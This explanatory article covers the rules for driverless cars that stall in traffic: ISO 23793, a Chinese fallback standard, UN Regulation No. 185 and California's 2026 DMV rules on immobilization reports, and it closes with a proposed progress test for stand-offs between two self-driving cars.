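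San Francisco's county transportation authority complained in January 2023 about driverless cars that stopped in travel lanes for minutes to hours. According to the California State Assembly, the reported stops were concentrated downtown, at junctions, on bus and bicycle routes, and on the 12 percent of streets where more than 68 percent of severe and fatal crashes occur. The actual stops may be less concentrated, because people are more likely to see and report a stopped car on a busy street, but a stop there is also more likely to hurt someone.

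The choice depends on how the two risks compare. Suppose a car stopped in a fast lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance per minute of being hit from behind, and pulling over has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an equally bad crash. After six seconds, staying put is more dangerous than pulling over. If the car has just hit a pedestrian and there is a 1 in 10 chance that she is underneath, staying put is safer for the first 100 minutes, by which time help should have arrived. These numbers are invented, but they show why a car can need different fallbacks on the same street before and after a collision.

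### What current rules require

The standard ISO 23793 covers *minimal risk manoeuvres*, the movements an automated vehicle makes to reach a safe stop. Its first part, published in 2024, deals with stopping straight ahead and stopping within the lane. A car could carry out either manoeuvre correctly and still block the road for an hour.

A Chinese standard ranks the places where a self-driving car may stop if the person who must be ready to take over fails to respond. China published it in July 2026, and it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the car must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it may stop in its lane. These rules take account of the harm that a stopped car does to others, but they cover how a trip ends,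 not how a hesitant car continues.

#### The UN regulation

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them, Regulation No. 185, will bind the countries that have joined the underlying agreement unless they object or choose not to apply it, according to a United Nations notice of 30 July 2026.

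The regulation's clause on "unreasonable disruption to traffic" comes close to a progress requirement. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the United Kingdom proposes guidance clarifying that the clause permits normal interactions, such as slowing for traffic lights or waiting to turn across oncoming traffic. This is sensible, but a car that never classifies a gap as safe enough is also waiting to turn, and the authorities would have to decide when its wait becomes unreasonable.

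There may be no fixed test for stand-offs. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) includes a report in which one of the drafting group's leaders explained that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its *safety case* (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe), and monitoring of vehicles on the road. A manufacturer could include evidence about stand-offs in its safety case, but it could also concentrate on collisions.

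Monitoring also has gaps. Besides the missing report for stops in unsafe places, SAE noted in April that the draft did not require a report of a failed fallback when a vehicle stopped stably but came into conflict with others on the way. A pull-over that endangered someone could thus count as successful under that item, although a crash might have to be reported under other items.

#### California's 2026 rules

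California is more specific about vehicles that block traffic. Rules approved on 28 April 2026 require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Emergency officials can electronically close an area to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave. The DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet or where, how fast and in what weather it operates.

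Both deadlines apply to the company's response, so a company can meet the two-minute deadline by sending the order to leave, even if a stuck car doesn't move. The 30-second limit covers a firefighter's call to the company but not a car's own request for remote assistance, the kind that piled up during the blackout.

Companies must also report every *vehicle immobilization*, which the California State Assembly defines as a case where a driverless car stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and needs a person to retrieve or drive it, at the scene or remotely. The report must state how long the car was stopped and what the company tried before someone took over. It must also say whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stopped on rail tracks, or was one of several of the company's cars immobilized at the same time. Before this requirement, the DMV had learned of such stops only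 from social media and the news.

These reports will help regulators find the worst stalls, but the definition of immobilization leaves out cars that eventually drive on by themselves. Nearly all of Waymo's recorded stops in the blackout ended that way, so they would not have counted, even though some may have lasted many minutes. A livelock would not count either if the cars eventually got through.

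The reports can affect a company's permit. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a manufacturer that applies to deploy driverless cars to submit a safety case and a summary of its immobilizations over the previous 12 months. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when they see a driverless car commit an alleged traffic violation, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. These notices could cover some cars that block traffic illegally, but police can issue them only after the car has caused the problem.

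None of these provisions is a pass/fail test of progress. For such a test, an examiner could place two identical self-driving cars at opposite ends of a street wide enough for only one car, with remote assistance switched off. In at least 95 of 100 trials, both cars would have to get through within, say, two minutes without touching anything. The examiner should then repeat the test with a person driving one of the cars, because a fixed wait that works well with people can fail every time two identical self-driving cars meet.
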